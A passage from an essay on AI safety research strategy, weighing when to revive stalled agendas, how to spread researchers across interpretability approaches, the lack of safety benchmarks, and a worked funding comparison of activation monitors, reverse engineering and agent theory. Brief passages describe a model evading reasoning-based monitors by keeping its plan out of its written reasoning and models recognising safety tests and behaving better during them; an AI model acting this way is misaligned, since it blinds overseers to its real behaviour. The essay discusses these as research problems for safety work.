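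The maps remain in use because they take a few lines of code and usually look plausible, and because no one has a list of correct explanations to score them against. Researchers later ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found that some of the usual scores were nearly the same for a trained language model as for a random one. Scores have not prevented repeated failure elsewhere in safety research either. Researchers have kept proposing defences against deliberately manipulated inputs, and stronger attacks soon broke those defences.

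### How much patience history supports

Most dropped research directions never return, so the decades that neural networks took to succeed are a poor reason to expect a stalled agenda to revive, unless some sign distinguishes it from others that have stalled. People who want to continue with an unfashionable agenda often cite this history to argue that five years without results prove little, but bad ideas go without results too. The history does give reason to doubt any confident claim that an agenda is dead.

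Short timelines weaken the case further. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human preferences, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. If he is right, an agenda that takes 17 years to reach a breakthrough, as neural networks did after 1995, will be no help. MIRI drew a similar conclusion from its own forecasts. But such forecasts are uncertain, and someone who sees a 40% chance of danger within three years should still give 60% of the weight to what happens after that.

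The record better supports funding a few researchers on an unpopular safety agenda, as the Canadian programme did for deep learning, than betting heavily on one. Documenting failures also matters. If MIRI had published its failed attempts and explained why they failed, future researchers could tell whether the same obstacles remained.

### Spreading people out or concentrating them

The tests of forecasting suggest that nobody can predict which agenda will work, which is a reason to pursue several. Early results can also mislead. In a bandit problem, for example, researchers can drop the better method after an unlucky run. Safety work has another reason for variety, because partial methods can be combined. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But if both read the same written reasoning, a model may evade both by keeping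 its plan out of that reasoning, in which case the second monitor adds no protection.

The argument against splitting people between agendas is that an agenda may need a minimum effort before it produces anything. If two agendas each need 60 people to build their tools, and only 60 people are available, both fail if the people are split evenly. The transformer may owe part of its lead to such shared tools, and sparse autoencoders had them because so many people worked on sparse autoencoders.

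For interpretability, the numbers suggest spreading researchers a little more widely across approaches. A 2025 survey, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering*, estimated that 100–200 people worked full-time on reverse engineering, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* put pragmatic interpretability at 30–60. Both groups were well past the size at which one more person could determine whether tools exist. These estimates are rough, and the priorities of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed since. The danger now may be that too many people leave reverse engineering at once because two respected teams did.

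### When nobody agrees on the score

Benchmarks helped machine learning drop layer-by-layer pretraining within a few years. AI safety has no benchmark for its main goal, which is that a future, more capable system does no serious harm. Researchers can only measure substitutes, and a method can score well on a substitute without advancing the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only if the model openly reminds itself to lie. Such a detector would do very well on an easy test and fail against real deception.

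A model can also recognise a safety test and behave better during it, which was never a problem with ImageNet. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% would have looked like a success for whatever training method came before it. AI safety is therefore more likely than ordinary machine learning to keep a bad agenda, which can score well for years, and to drop a good one, which may have no score to show a sceptical funder.

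AI systems that can retest old ideas with little effort could help with the second problem. The return to neurons is partly an example, since AI agents did the tedious work of describing them. Suppose agents retest all 75 abandoned directions in the invented field from earlier, 5 of which are good, using a test that passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The test would pass 4 good directions and 7 bad ones. A direction picked at random from those 11 would have a 36% chance of being good, compared with under 7% for one picked from the original 75.

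A poor test removes most of this benefit. If it passes 60% of the good directions and 40% of the bad ones, the list has 3 good directions and 28 bad ones, so a direction picked from it has about a 10% chance of being good. Models already choose experiments well when they get a reliable score, as in TasteVal, but safety research often lacks one. Cheap agents therefore make a good test more valuable, and building such tests may be worth more than another round of work on any one method.

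### A worked choice among three agendas

Suppose a funder has $10 million to add to one of three agendas. The figures are invented, and for simplicity, funding half of an agenda's cost gives it half the chance of success it would have if fully funded.

| Agenda | Full cost | Chance it works | Share of the danger it removes if it works | Years until usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors that read a model's activations | $10 million | 50% | 10% | 1 |
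| Full reverse engineering | $20 million | 20% | 60% | 5 |
| Mathematical theory of agents | $10 million | 5% | 90% | 15 |

With no deadline, $10 million spent on monitors removes 50% × 10% = 5% of the danger on average. Reverse engineering removes 20% × 60% = 12% for $20 million, or 6% per $10 million, compared with 4.5% for theory. Reverse engineering is slightly ahead, but the three are close.

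Now suppose an agenda helps only if it is usable before the danger arrives. A worried funder thinks there is a 60% chance that the danger arrives in year 3, a 25% chance in year 10 and a 15% chance in year 20. A calmer funder puts these chances at 10%, 30% and 60%. Each funder multiplies an agenda's benefit by the chance that the agenda is ready in time.

| Danger removed by $10 million | No deadline | Worried funder | Calmer funder |
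|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Reverse engineering | 6.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| Theory | 4.5% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The two funders agree about how likely each agenda is to work, but they choose differently because they disagree about how much time is left. Reverse engineering is a better choice than monitors only if the chance of having at least five years is above 5 in 6, or about 83%. If reverse engineering were twice as likely to succeed, that threshold would fall to about 42%, but the worried funder would still choose monitors because their estimate is lower than that.

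The calmer funder's choice is much less secure. If the chance that reverse engineering works is 18% instead of 20%, monitors become the better investment, and no one can estimate such a chance to within two percentage points. This funder's choice depends more on those odds than on the deadline, so dividing the money would be sensible.

The worried funder's choice also depends on assumptions about how much danger monitors remove and how fast research goes. Critics of modest, practical work think it removes very little of the danger. If working monitors removed less than about 5% of it, rather than the assumed 10%, reverse engineering would be the better choice even with the short deadline. It would also be the better choice if AI agents cut the time it needs from five years to two, because it would then be ready before the danger in every case and its value would return to 6%. Cammarata's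 claim that researchers can study neurons directly, with agents doing most of the work, therefore matters more to someone who expects danger soon than to someone who expects it late.
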